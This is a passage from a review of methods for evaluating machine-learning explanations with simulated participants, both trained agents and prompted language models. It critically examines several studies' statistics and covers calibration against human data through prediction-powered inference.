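The comparisons so far mostly checked agents against human results that already existed. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, used agents to make predictions and then ran the human study. They also changed what they compared. For three artificial models with known formulas, they built attributions with chosen properties:

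- **Faithful** attributions reproduce the model's output near the input as closely as possible.
- **Robust** attributions stay the same when the input changes slightly.
- **Sparse** attributions use few features.
- **Sparse and robust** attributions do both.

The last three were as faithful as their other properties allowed.

The agent was a decision tree at most two levels deep. It learned from ten examples and worked with rounded numbers, to make it more like a person in a short experiment. For forward simulation, one version added up only the two largest contributions, to imitate someone in a hurry.

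Nofshin and colleagues ran 18 combinations of task, model and agent. For the human study, they chose four that showed clear differences. Participants answered questions about alien patients so that they could not rely on what they already knew. Of the 287 people recruited, 156 passed the comprehension check, which left about ten per condition.

The agents had predicted 17 differences between kinds of explanation. Seven were statistically significant among all participants, and 13 among the better-scoring half of each group. No clear difference was in the opposite direction to a prediction. All three predictions about a task where people checked whether a model had used a forbidden feature held. None of the five predictions about forward simulation under time pressure held for participants as a whole.

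The 13 out of 17 is weaker evidence than it seems. Nofshin and colleagues selected the better half of participants by their scores on the same test they were analysing. This removes most of the people who failed to use the explanations and makes each group look more uniform than it was, so the p-values are too low. They had also chosen many of the test questions because agents answered them correctly only with the explanation expected to be best. The lack of reversals is only mildly reassuring, because groups of ten are too small to reveal anything but a large reversal.

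Still, seven confirmed predictions from such small groups are a better result than a matching null. The failed predictions suggest that time pressure affected people more than limiting the agent's arithmetic to two features affected the agent.

People sometimes did better than agents, so an agent's accuracy is not an upper limit on what people can do. On the forbidden-feature task, many people realized that any contribution other than zero meant the model had used the feature. The agent, a decision tree, learned a higher cut-off from its ten examples and missed small contributions.

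The experiment also tested when faithfulness helps. People checking for a forbidden feature did best with the most faithful attributions, because the others could leave out a small but real contribution. They did not do best with the most faithful attributions in counterfactual simulation. Suppose a patient's risk score rises overall by 1 point per unit of some measurement, but fluctuates by up to 2 points either side of that trend, and at the patient's current value it is falling by 3 points per unit. The most faithful local attribution is −3, but if the measurement rises by ten units, the score will rise by at least 6 points, as the overall trend suggests.

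Agents did best with robust attributions, which capture the trend and leave out the waves. Across all participants, robust attributions were significantly better than sparse ones, but they were better than the most faithful ones only among the better-scoring half. Because the numbers in the robust attributions never changed, some people ignored them and succeeded by working out the rule from the examples.

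### Modelling how people reason

A decision tree can match people's average scores while reasoning differently from them. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) instead built a cognitive model from strategies they had observed people using. They asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting the outputs of models that classified wine, forests and incomes. Each student worked with two of three displays, in separate sessions: one with no explanation, one with attributions, and one with scores that showed how important each feature was but not the direction of its effect.

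The students used four main strategies:

- **Fixed features.** They decided which features usually mattered and ignored the rest, along with any explanation.
- **Highlighted features.** They looked at the features the explanation marked as important and recalled cases with similar values.
- **Adding up.** They weighed the contributions for each answer against one another.
- **Importance patterns.** They looked for patterns in the importance scores and ignored the features' values, which is a mistake.

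CoAX implements each strategy as a program with a limited memory. For strategies based on recalling similar cases, the weight of a remembered case is:

$$S = e^{-\alpha d} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{t}}$$

Here *d* is the difference between the remembered case and the current one, *t* is the time since the participant saw the remembered case, and α controls how quickly the weight falls as *d* grows. A case seen four steps ago has half the weight of an equally similar one seen one step ago. CoAX drops cases that are too old. The probability of an answer is its share of the total weight.

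Suppose a member of the lender's staff remembers two applications, and α is 10. One was refused four steps ago and differs from the current application by 0.1, so its weight is 0.368 × 0.5 = 0.184. The other was approved in the previous step and differs by 0.3, so its weight is 0.050. Under the model, the chance that this person predicts a refusal is 0.184 / 0.234 = 79 percent.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues then collected predictions from 335 online participants and found the strategy and settings that best fitted each person's answers in each test session. They compared CoAX with three ordinary machine-learning models on two measures, and lower is better on both. Log loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that a model gave to the participant's actual answer. A model that always gives 50 percent scores 0.69. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a penalty for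 each adjustable setting, because extra settings make it easier to fit any set of answers.

| Measure and explanation | Decision tree | Nearest neighbours | Neural network | CoAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss, none | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.61 | **0.47** |
| Log loss, importance | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.60 | **0.38** |
| Log loss, attribution | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.43 | **0.31** |
| BIC, none | 27.7 | 26.7 | 27.7 | **26.0** |
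| BIC, importance | 27.4 | 27.0 | 27.4 | **25.8** |
| BIC, attribution | 26.7 | 22.3 | **21.3** | 25.7 |

CoAX has the best log loss for every kind of explanation, but its lead on BIC is small, and for attributions it loses to two of the simpler models. (The paper's own table highlights CoAX there, although its value is not the lowest.) The formula shows why:

$$\text{BIC} = k \ln n + 2n \times \text{log loss}$$

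Each session had *n* = 18 answers. For attributions, the log loss accounts for 2 × 18 × 0.31 = 11.2 of CoAX's score of 25.7. The remaining 14.5 is the penalty, which corresponds to *k* = 5 settings. The neural network's penalty is 5.8, which corresponds to two settings. By this measure, CoAX's closer fit to people who saw attributions does not justify its three extra settings.

Simulated participants with the fitted settings closely matched the average accuracy of real groups, with a correlation of 0.988. On the wine task, for example, people with attributions were 83.8 percent accurate and simulated participants were 80.9 percent accurate. The strategies and settings came from the same people, so this match does not test prediction. A stronger test would be to fit CoAX to one group and use it to predict how another group performs with a new kind of explanation.

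CoAX is more useful than an ordinary agent for finding out why an explanation fails, because an ordinary agent's accuracy would not show how many people were ignoring the explanation. When people saw importance scores, the fixed-features strategy, which ignores the explanation, was the best fit for 22 to 35 percent of sessions, depending on the dataset. When people saw attributions, the adding-up strategy fitted every session not classed as random guessing. This suggests that showing the direction of each contribution makes an explanation much easier to use.

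Bin Rawshan and colleagues also simulated experiments they had not run on people, with more features, more practice and other explanation methods. Simulated participants did worse with LIME attributions than with SHAP attributions. The researchers suggest this may be because LIME is less faithful. They present such results as hypotheses to test on people.

### Faithfulness and agent accuracy for the same explanations

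Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, scored the same explanations on faithfulness and on how much they helped an agent. The explained models judged whether one sentence follows from another, or whether evidence supports a claim. The explanations highlighted single words, pairs of words or pairs of phrases, with each pair taking one word or phrase from each text.

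Sun and colleagues made 12 comparisons, one for each combination of two datasets, two models and three ways of computing importance. They kept the number of highlighted words equal so that phrases would not score better just by showing more text. They measured faithfulness with versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that count how often the model's answer changes. To measure usefulness, they trained one agent to predict the model's answers with the explanations and another without them, and compared their scores.

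The table shows how often each kind of explanation came first. The agent columns differ only in how the agent received the explanation.

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Agent, marked in the text | Agent, added after the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | **7** | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Word pairs | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Phrase pairs | 0 | **7** | **10** | **8** |

Whether faithfulness agrees with usefulness to agents therefore depends on the faithfulness metric. Phrase pairs usually helped agents most and usually had the best sufficiency, but they never had the best comprehensiveness. Sun and colleagues think this is because phrases include surrounding words that make the text more coherent but have little effect on the model's answer. Keeping these words helps preserve the meaning, but they take up part of what a comprehensiveness test removes.

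These counts are a rough comparison, since some wins were by as little as 0.1 points and the paper doesn't calculate a correlation between faithfulness and agent scores. (The paper's text gives nine wins for phrase pairs in the first agent column, but its detailed results show ten.) The results also depended on the format of the explanations. For BERT, one of the two models, phrase pairs won five of six comparisons when symbols marked them in the text but only two of six when they came after the text. People might also respond to a change in format, but not necessarily in the same way.

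No people took part, but Sun and colleagues argue that agents are a reliable substitute. They cite earlier work by Pruthi and colleagues, who trained "student" models to imitate a "teacher" model. The students had explanations during training but not during the test, so the explanations could not give away the test answers. A student could benefit only by learning something about the teacher that carried over to new inputs.

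Sun and colleagues say this automated measure correlates strongly with human studies, but *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* describes the same work as showing a significant gap between the human and automated results. Given this conflict, the student–teacher work is poor support for replacing people with agents, although withholding explanations during the test is still a sensible precaution.

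### Leaked answers and unfaithful explanations

The main objection to agents is that any explanation that reveals the answer scores well, whether or not it is faithful. If the lender's software always listed income first for approvals and card use first for refusals, its explanations would get a perfect score, whatever the real reasons were.

Faithful explanations can leak answers too. Adding an applicant's SHAP values to the average score gives the model's output, and an agent can learn to add these numbers without learning how income or card use affects other applicants. In the SimEvals experiments, agents with SHAP explanations reached 99.3 percent accuracy on forward simulation.

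The SimEvals researchers accept that their agents don't check faithfulness. They recommend separately measuring explanations' faithfulness and their stability from one run to the next, and giving less weight to high agent scores when explanations are complicated. More broadly, they reply that agents are for choosing which explanations to test on people, and that a human study is still needed to determine which ones help.

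This answers part of the objection well. If an agent wrongly favours a leaky explanation, the human study can catch the mistake, provided that it tests people on inputs other than the ones explained. The mistake would then waste only one group of participants. In the earlier costing, cutting eight explanation methods to three would reduce the pay for three tasks from £10,125 to £4,500, and the saving would more than cover a few wasted groups.

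The reply works less well for explanations that agents wrongly reject, because nobody will test those on people. An explanation might help people mainly by drawing their attention to something in the input that they would otherwise have missed. A well-trained agent would find it without the explanation, so its performance would not improve. Professionals may also combine an explanation with knowledge that the agent lacks. Researchers can reduce the risk of rejecting useful explanations by trying several kinds of agent and several amounts of training, and by including one or two rejected methods in the human study as a check.

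Screening out unfaithful explanations early also makes it harder to detect whether faithfulness predicts usefulness, because the remaining methods have similar faithfulness scores. A lender choosing an explanation should still screen this way, but a human study testing that link should deliberately include some explanations with low faithfulness and some with low agent scores.

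## Language models as simulated participants

A prompted language model is quick to set up for a new study. It can start from the instructions a person would get and already has general knowledge about loans, films and blood tests, whereas a trained agent has to learn each task from labelled examples. But the language model's answers may draw on knowledge that real participants lack, or on a published account of the study it is supposed to simulate.

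### Turning a study into prompts

To simulate the lender's phone staff, a researcher would write a prompt containing instructions, some past applications with the model's decisions, a new application, and a question with a fixed set of answers. In the explanation condition, the past applications would come with their SHAP values. The control prompt would be the same but without these values. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, begin several prompts with "Pretend you are a participant in a user study". They ask the language model to reason step by step and then put its answer between set markers, so that a program can read it.

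A researcher can attach a chart or saliency map as an image, if the language model accepts images, or convert it to text. For most tasks, Kenny and colleagues wrote feature attributions as names with numbers. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) listed the 25 words with the strongest attributions. Converting a chart to text can make an explanation look easier to use than it is, because people may make their mistakes when reading the chart.

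People also learn during a session. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, compared two ways of handling this. In one, each prompt included the earlier questions and the language model's answers. In the other, each question stood alone, so the researchers had to add worked examples and keep each confidence question with the prediction it referred to.

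Finally, the researcher runs each prompt many times. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the answers vary. Kenny and colleagues ran one task 77 times per model, but 77 runs are not 77 people. The variation in a group's answers has two parts:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{variance within each person} + \text{variance between people}$$

Repeating one prompt to a language model imitates, at best, the variation within one person's answers. In Baer and colleagues' heatmap experiment, most of the variation came from differences between people. The spread of a language model's answers is therefore a poor guide to how many participants a human study needs.

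Small changes in prompt wording seem to have little effect on a model's answers. Kenny and colleagues replaced one to five words in each prompt for GPT-5 mini, and its most common answer stayed the same in 148 of 150 cases. They ran this test on only one model and one task.

### Participant, judge or reader

Language models play three roles in research on explanations, and each supports a different conclusion:

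- **Participant.** The language model does the task, such as predicting loan decisions with and without attributions, and the researcher scores its answers. The result is evidence about people only if people would respond in a similar way.
- **Judge.** The language model rates the explanation, for example 6 out of 7 for clarity. This imitates an opinion survey, and people's own ratings are a poor guide to usefulness.
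- **Reader.** The explanation is meant for the language model. If the lender used an AI agent to review refusals before sending them, a test on that agent would measure usefulness directly, and no human study would be needed to confirm it.

Using language models as readers could become common where there are too many explanations for people to evaluate. Mills and colleagues mention one such case, a project that explained every neuron in the language model GPT-2 XL.

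### One study and seven models

Bombassei De Bona and colleagues simulated part of an experiment by Celar and Byrne. In that experiment, an app made predictions about a familiar topic (whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving) or an unfamiliar one (whether a chemical was safe). Its explanations were either causal, naming what led to the prediction, or counterfactual, describing a change that would have altered it. Participants rated how helpful 16 explanations were. They then predicted the app's output for 16 new cases without explanations and said how confident they were.

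For each of these three measures, the analysis tested the effects of explanation type and familiarity and whether the two interacted, which gave nine results to reproduce. The best two of the seven models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o Mini, each matched six. All seven did best on the prediction task, where Qwen matched every result, and worst on confidence.

Six out of nine is a modest score. Someone who guessed each result by flipping a coin would get at least six right about 25 percent of the time, and at least one of seven people doing this would get six or more right 87 percent of the time. This comparison is rough, because a match also depended on which average was higher and the nine results are not independent. Still, the best model's score is weak evidence when researchers pick that model after seeing the human results.

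Averaging several runs before the analysis improved agreement in 11 of 14 comparisons and left the other three unchanged. But averaging removes variation that significance tests depend on, so the number of runs a researcher averages can change which effects look significant.

### Five studies and 14 models

Kenny and colleagues ran the broadest test so far. They adapted five human studies and gave them to 14 language models, including several versions of GPT and Claude, and five models with downloadable weights. For four of the studies, they used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how closely each model's ranking of the explanations matched people's. The correlation is 1 when the order is the same and −1 when it is reversed.

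| Task | Human result, best first | Average correlation | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a rule | Counterfactual explanations (63.6% correct), causal explanations (61.4%), none (59.0%) | 0.71 | −0.50 to 1.00 |
| Deciding with AI advice | Similar examples, no AI, feature attributions | 0.67 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| Choosing a film | Six ways to explain a recommendation | 0.76 | 0.41 to 0.90 |
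| Improving a model | Facts about data and model, data only, model only | 0.57 | −0.50 to 1.00 |
| Acting on advice | People preferred cheaper changes | 0.51 | 0.15 to 0.76 |
| Average of all five | | 0.65 | 0.31 to 0.88 |

All 14 models had a positive average, and GPT-5 mini had the highest. Kenny and colleagues conclude that language models are a useful addition to human studies but not a replacement.

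The average correlation of 0.65 is less impressive than it looks because three of the five tasks compare only three conditions, and ranking three conditions at random would give a correlation of at least 0.5 half the time. On the AI advice task, nine of the 14 models scored exactly 0.5. If people rank three explanations A, B, C, then the orders B, A, C and A, C, B both score 0.5, but only the second puts A first, which matters to a researcher choosing which explanation to test on people.

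The 14 models learned from overlapping data and saw the same materials, so they are not 14 independent tests and may share the same mistakes. Adding more models would still leave only five human results to compare them with.

In the film task, people gave five of the six conditions similar average ratings, between 4.93 and 5.25 out of 7, and gave the sixth 3.94. A language model that ranked the worst explanation last and the others at random would have an average correlation of about 0.43. The models averaged 0.76, which is clearly better, so this task provides some of the stronger evidence.

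Acting on advice is scored differently. The language models read plans for getting a rejected loan approved and rated how willing they would be to carry them out. The score is the correlation between this willingness and how little each plan changes the application. It shows that the models, like people, give higher ratings to easier plans, but not how closely their ratings match people's. A higher score could even mean that the size of the change affects a model's ratings more than it affects people's. Without this task, the average score is about 0.68.

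### Uncertain rankings

Kenny and colleagues give a 95 percent interval of 0.54 to 0.67 for the overall average. They calculated it by resampling the language models' answers while keeping the human order fixed, so it doesn't account for uncertainty in the human order, which could be large. In the rule-learning study, people did only 2.4 points better with causal explanations than with none. If 2.4 points were the true gap and its standard error were 3 points, a repeat with new people would reverse their order about one time in five.

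Even with the human order fixed, some individual scores are very uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the human order perfectly on the model improvement task, but the interval for its score runs from −1 to 1.

Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored −0.50 on that task, although both reproduced the human order exactly on rule learning and AI advice. A model that succeeds on one task may therefore fail on another. The intervals for the two negative scores run from −1 to about 0.5, so those scores could be due to chance.

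The model improvement task was difficult to simulate. In the original study, 70 healthcare professionals used a dashboard to edit the training data of a diabetes model and then retrained it. The language models had five attempts to choose which features and data to keep, and their score was the accuracy of their best attempt. Kenny and colleagues found that only 40 of 420 fourth attempts beat every earlier attempt. Accuracy was measured on 116 test cases, so one extra correct case raised it by 0.86 percentage points, and 19 of the 40 improvements were exactly that size. Differences this small can easily put three conditions in the wrong order.

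### Replaced materials and a ceiling

For most of the tasks, the language models did not do quite what the people had done:

- **Learning a rule.** The original study used a well-known formula for blood alcohol. The language models had probably seen it in training, so the researchers invented a rule with five unnamed variables. The human participants could use everyday knowledge about drinking, which had no equivalent in the new task.
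- **Deciding with AI advice.** The original cases were unavailable, so the researchers rebuilt similar ones from public census data.
- **Choosing a film.** The original materials were lost. The researchers used the six explanations, out of 21, that the old paper described in enough detail, and a placeholder for the film's title.
- **Acting on advice.** The original materials were again unavailable. The new task used German credit records and 200 plans for 39 applicants.

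The new materials could therefore account for disagreement and for some of the agreement. In the film task, language models may also have memorized the published results. When Kenny and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the original ratings, its answers correlated with them at only 0.21, which makes simple recall unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

In the second half of the AI advice study, people read short biographies and guessed each person's profession. The language models were already so accurate without help that explanations could improve their answers only slightly. If a model gets 95 percent right on its own, the best possible explanation can add only 5 percentage points, and the ranking of explanations may be due to chance. Kenny and colleagues left this half out of their main results and warn that text classification is prone to this problem.

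They also left out a second measure of cost from the loan task, and they say they decided to do so after seeing the results. Both exclusions have reasonable explanations, but a preregistered test on new studies would give a more reliable average.

### When the order survives

Kenny and colleagues also work out when a language model will rank two explanations as people do, even if its scores are wrong. Let *h* be people's average score with an explanation, *m* the language model's average score, and *e* = *m* − *h* the language model's error. For explanations A and B:

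$$m_A - m_B = (h_A - h_B) + (e_A - e_B)$$

An error that is the same for both explanations cancels out. If people do better with A, the language model is certain to agree whenever its two errors differ by less than the human gap:

$$|e_A - e_B| < h_A - h_B$$

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. A larger difference that favours A exaggerates the gap but does not change the order.

Suppose the lender's staff predict 70 percent of decisions correctly with A and 64 percent with B. A language model does better with both, but B suits it especially well:

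| Explanation | People | Language model's error | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | +12 | 82% |
| B | 64% | +20 | 84% |
| A minus B | +6 | −8 | −2 |

The 8-point difference in error outweighs the 6-point human gap, so the language model ranks B first. Sampling more answers makes this wrong ranking more likely. B comes out ahead about 65 percent of the time with 100 independent answers per explanation, 88 percent with 1,000, and almost always with 10,000. A narrow interval around the language model's result would then make the researcher very confident in the wrong choice.

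The same caution applies to Kenny and colleagues' advice on sample size. They found that 100 answers from a language model recovered about 93 percent of the pairwise orderings produced by its full set of answers, and 300 recovered about 97 percent. These figures measure how quickly the model's own ranking stabilizes, not whether people would agree with it.

If a researcher knew that the language model's errors on any two explanations never differed by more than 8 points, they could conclude that any gap above 8 points in the model's scores was in the same direction as the gap in human scores. But the errors are differences from human scores, so finding such a limit requires a human study.

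Large gaps between conditions in human results should therefore be easier for language models to reproduce. Across 26 pairs of conditions, Kenny and colleagues found a correlation of 0.54 between the size of the human gap and the share of language models that ordered the pair correctly. The pairs overlap, so they provide less evidence than 26 separate pairs would. This pattern makes language models less useful for comparing good explanation methods, because the gaps between those methods are probably small.

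### Predicting forecasts with GPT-4

*XForecast* (Aksu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 as a participant to score written explanations of forecasts. GPT-4 received a series of past numbers and predicted how a forecasting model would continue it, with or without advice based on the explanation. A useful explanation should bring GPT-4's prediction closer to the model's forecast. In a second version, GPT-4 wrote a program to generate a new series that fitted the explanation, to check that the explanation did more than describe one forecast.

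Much of the improvement had little to do with the forecast being explained. For one forecasting model on tourism data, GPT-4's error was 0.455 with no explanation and 0.291 with the real one. An explanation of a random forecast reduced the error to 0.341, about 70 percent of the full improvement. The explanations also summarized the past numbers, which seems to have helped GPT-4 regardless of which forecast they described.

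To check the scores against people, Aksu and colleagues asked participants to draw forecasts for 20 series before and after reading the explanation. Explanations that the metrics had labelled useful improved people's forecasts by 5 percent, and the others made them 11 percent worse. Agreement between the labels and people's results was 0.42 on Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

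Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If half of the explanations fell into each category, chance agreement would be 0.5, and a kappa of 0.42 would mean agreement on about 71 percent, or 14 of the 20. With so few examples, the 95 percent interval for kappa would run from roughly 0 to 0.8. When people instead saw the model's forecast and said whether the explanation was useful, kappa was 0.58.

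Even these figures may be too favorable. The researchers chose the 20 examples from cases where both versions of their metric agreed, which leaves out the doubtful ones. They also chose GPT-4 over Llama-3 because explanations helped GPT-4 more. Llama-3 predicted better than GPT-4 without explanations and gained almost nothing from them. The choice makes sense because their metric needs a participant that can use explanations. But GPT-4's gains can't show that explanations help participants in general, just as a study couldn't show this if it recruited only people who had benefited from explanations before.

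### A test where explanations did not help

Mills and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict how two smaller language models would answer yes-or-no questions about topics such as hiring and moral dilemmas. GPT-4 saw ten similar questions with the smaller model's answers and, except in the control, explanations of those answers. It then predicted the smaller model's answer to a new question without seeing an explanation for that answer, because the explanation could have revealed it.

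None of the four explanation methods reliably improved GPT-4's predictions. The score measures how far GPT-4's predicted probabilities were from the real ones, and zero is perfect. For one model, the control scored 0.10 and the explanation methods scored 0.09 or 0.10. For the other, the control scored 0.08 and the methods scored between 0.08 and 0.10.

A null result like this could mean that GPT-4 can't use explanations at all. Mills and colleagues ruled that out by testing GPT-4 on an artificial model whose workings they knew. GPT-4's score, where lower is better, was 0.54 with no explanation, 0.30 with a vague but true description of the model, and 0.16 with the exact weights. Researchers who use language models as participants should include a check like this, because otherwise they can't tell whether an explanation was useless or the participant was unable to use it.

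Ten people also spent 40 hours each making predictions on five of the topics. Overall, no explanation method was clearly better than the control for them either. But word lists and the smaller model's own reasoning helped people predict its hiring decisions, while GPT-4 did equally well without them. GPT-4 was more accurate than people on almost every topic. Mills and colleagues infer that their benchmark is more likely to miss a real benefit than to show a false one, because GPT-4 can often work out from examples what people notice only with an explanation.

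### Ratings from a language model

*XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to rate explanations from five methods, including SHAP and LIME. The model rated them from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, actionability and faithfulness, while playing a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user.

The researchers compared GPT-5.4's ratings with those of 48 people and found a correlation of 0.69. They calculated it from 32 pairs of average ratings, but these cover only four explanations, each rated on eight qualities. Much of the correlation could arise because people and GPT-5.4 both rate some qualities higher than others. If both rate every explanation higher for clarity than for actionability, the correlation can be high even if they disagree about which explanation is best.

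Correlations for a single quality avoid this problem, but each is based on only four data points. They ranged from 1.00 for both simplicity and transparency to −0.89 for actionability, where GPT-5.4 nearly reversed people's ranking. The comparison also averaged over the four roles, so it can't show whether GPT-5.4 playing a manager rates explanations as managers do.

The faithfulness ratings are especially suspect. Their correlation with a metric similar to deletion was only −0.13. Jacovi and Goldberg object to people judging faithfulness by reading an explanation, and their objection also applies to GPT-5.4, which could not run the explained model. The prompt named the explanation method, and the method accounted for about 87 percent of the variation in the faithfulness ratings, so GPT-5.4 may have relied on the reputations of SHAP and LIME.

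The ratings correlated much more strongly, at 0.66 to 0.75, with metrics of stability, which measure how little an attribution changes when the input changes slightly. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues warn that this may partly reflect a difference between SHAP and LIME, since SHAP was generally both more stable and more highly rated.

### Thousands of judgments and no people

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested whether well-written explanations help with a task. A model forecast a household's weekly electricity use, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned its SHAP values into short texts. Such texts had scored highly for quality in an earlier study. The same two language models then did five tasks, with and without the texts, making 2,730 judgments about 60 weeks of data. They acted as participants, although the paper calls them judges.

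| Task | Accuracy without text | Accuracy with text | Confidence (1–5) without and with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% | 3.81, 3.92 |
| The same, with a placebo group | 45.0% | 47.9% (placebo 45.8%) | 3.81, 3.95 (placebo 3.90) |
| Predict how a change in the input alters the forecast | 53.3% | 57.9% | 3.97, 4.00 |
| Learn from five explained weeks, then judge a new one | 36.4% | 40.5% | 3.57, 3.57 |
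| Recognize forecasts based on false data | 30.0% | 15.0% | 3.82, 3.89 |

In every row, both groups saw the SHAP values, so the table shows the effect of adding the text. The text did not significantly raise accuracy on any task, but this doesn't show that the texts were useless. On the input-change task, for example, accuracy rose by 4.6 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points even if all the judgments were independent.

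The placebo group saw a text about a different week. Its confidence was about as high as with the real text, so Lukassen and colleagues concluded that text raises confidence regardless of its content. The real text raised confidence by only 0.14 points on a five-point scale, which was significant, and the placebo raised it by 0.09, which narrowly missed significance. On the first task, the text did not significantly raise confidence, and most of the rise in confidence came from the SHAP values and accuracy statistics.

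The clearest result came from the false data. The researchers changed the record of past consumption to make it too low for cold weeks and too high for warm ones, then reran the forecasting model. The language models recognized 30 percent of these forecasts as unreliable without the text and 15 percent with it. On normal data, the text made no significant difference.

Faithfulness and usefulness conflict here. The texts described how the forecasting model had used the false numbers, as they were supposed to, but a sensible-sounding account of the calculation seems to have made the numbers look normal. If a power company used GPT-4o to screen its forecasts, this result would be direct evidence against giving it such texts, because GPT-4o would be the reader. If human staff did the screening, the result would only be a reason to run the same test on them.

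### What can carry over to people

A language model doesn't have to behave like a person to be useful for testing explanations. When it succeeds at a task using an explanation, this can show that the explanation contains enough information for the task, as it can with a trained agent. A simulation can also expose problems before researchers pay human participants, such as an explanation that leaks the answer or a task that is too easy.

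A simulated participant can't show how many people would read the explanation or how many would misunderstand it. If the prompt states what the explanation means, the model may be unable to make mistakes like describing only the heatmap's colours, as some of Baer and colleagues' participants did. Simulated answers also don't show how long people would take or whether they would lose patience.

It is particularly doubtful that results about confidence transfer from models to people. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues found that their models matched people worst on confidence, which is central to Lukassen and colleagues' argument. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that they observed only language models, and suggest that fluent text might reassure people even more easily. That is plausible, but their experiments can't test it. More general comparisons also give reasons for caution, including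 *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) and *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which is about simulated users of AI agents.

Researchers could use language models to test dozens of explanation methods for little money and see whether faithfulness predicts usefulness, but how much the models' results differ from people's may depend on how faithful the explanation is. A language model could calculate the right score from the lender's perfectly faithful list of 112 weights, but the list would be little help to most applicants. If language models generally benefit more than people do from exact, detailed explanations, a simulated study would find that faithfulness predicts usefulness even if it does not for people. Adding more explanation methods would make that false result look more certain.

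## Checking simulated participants against people

Researchers can detect errors like these only by comparing simulated answers with real ones. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, contrast two ways of doing so:

- **Validate, then simulate.** Researchers show that simulated and human answers match in some studies, then run new studies on simulated participants alone.
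- **Statistical calibration.** Researchers collect some human answers in every study and use them to correct the simulated ones.

Hullman and colleagues accept simulation alone for exploring ideas, but argue that a conclusion about people needs calibration.

### Why a match does not carry over to a new study

Suppose a language model's results match those of the lender's phone staff for SHAP and LIME, and the lender then tests a new explanation method on the model alone. Hullman and colleagues draw on an econometric analysis, *Large Language Models* (2024), to give two conditions that would make this safe.

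The relevant studies must not be in the language model's training data. Otherwise the model may match people's responses by reproducing memorized results, which won't help with a new method. Companies rarely release the training data of their most capable models, so researchers can usually rule this out only by using material newer than the model. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 comparisons between language models and people, only one of which tested predictions on new scenarios.

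The model's errors must also be unrelated to whatever the study compares, and high accuracy doesn't guarantee this. Suppose staff get 70 percent of their predictions right both with and without the new explanations, so the explanations don't help. The simulated answers match the real ones 90 percent of the time in both conditions. If all the mismatches turn wrong answers into right ones in the explanation condition, and right answers into wrong ones in the control, simulated accuracy is 80 percent with explanations and 60 percent without. The explanations then appear to add 20 points.

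That is the worst case, but milder versions also distort results. Hullman and colleagues describe a test in which labels that were 90 percent accurate produced 95 percent confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time. The lender could find such errors only by testing the new method on staff, which is the study it hoped to avoid.

In a comparison covering 156 published experiments, language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81 percent of main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that were not significant in people. At those rates, a significant simulated result would be about equally likely whether or not people showed the effect.

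If researchers pick the test cases at random from a defined list, a match between simulated participants and people supports a claim about that list. For example, if the lender lists 200 combinations of application and explanation and tests a random 40 on staff, it can estimate how well the language model predicts staff responses across all 200. The estimate doesn't apply to explanation methods that aren't on the list.

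### Correcting the simulated answers

The simplest form of calibration is prediction-powered inference (PPI). It takes the average simulated answer and adds the average human-minus-simulated gap on the items where both kinds of answer exist. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, write it as:

$$\text{corrected mean} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde{f}_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)$$

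Here $Y_i$ and $f_i$ are the human and simulated answers for the *n* shared items, and the $\tilde{f}_j$ are *N* further simulated answers with no human counterpart.

Suppose 200 of the lender's staff take the prediction test, half with attributions and half without. A language model predicts each person's score from their work record. It also predicts scores in both conditions for 5,000 colleagues who don't take the test.

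| | With attributions | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated mean, 5,000 colleagues | 82% | 70% |
| Simulated mean, 100 participants | 81% | 71% |
| Human mean, the same 100 participants | 74% | 68% |
| Human minus simulated (points) | −7 | −3 |
| Corrected mean | 75% | 67% |

The simulation alone gives a gain of 12 points, the participants alone give 6, and the corrected gain is 8. The language model overestimates scores in both groups, but the correction removes that bias. The corrected gain is larger than the participants' gain because the model predicted slightly below-average scores for the people who got attributions (81 against 82) and slightly above-average scores for the control group (71 against 70). The correction adjusts for these differences as chance results of who was assigned to which group.

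PPI doesn't require accurate simulated answers, but it does make other assumptions:

- The participants and the colleagues come from the same population. Profiles of typical adults would not do for a study of phone staff.
- The researcher uses the same language model and prompt for both sets, and has not tuned either on the participants' answers.
- There are enough participants to estimate the gap reliably.

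The lender also needs human participants in every condition, because a gap measured with SHAP may not apply to LIME. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) points out that the guarantee covers only the corrected estimate. The individual simulated answers remain as biased as before, so the lender can't use them to find out why staff misunderstood something.

### How many people the simulated answers are worth

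The variance of the corrected mean has two parts, one for each average:

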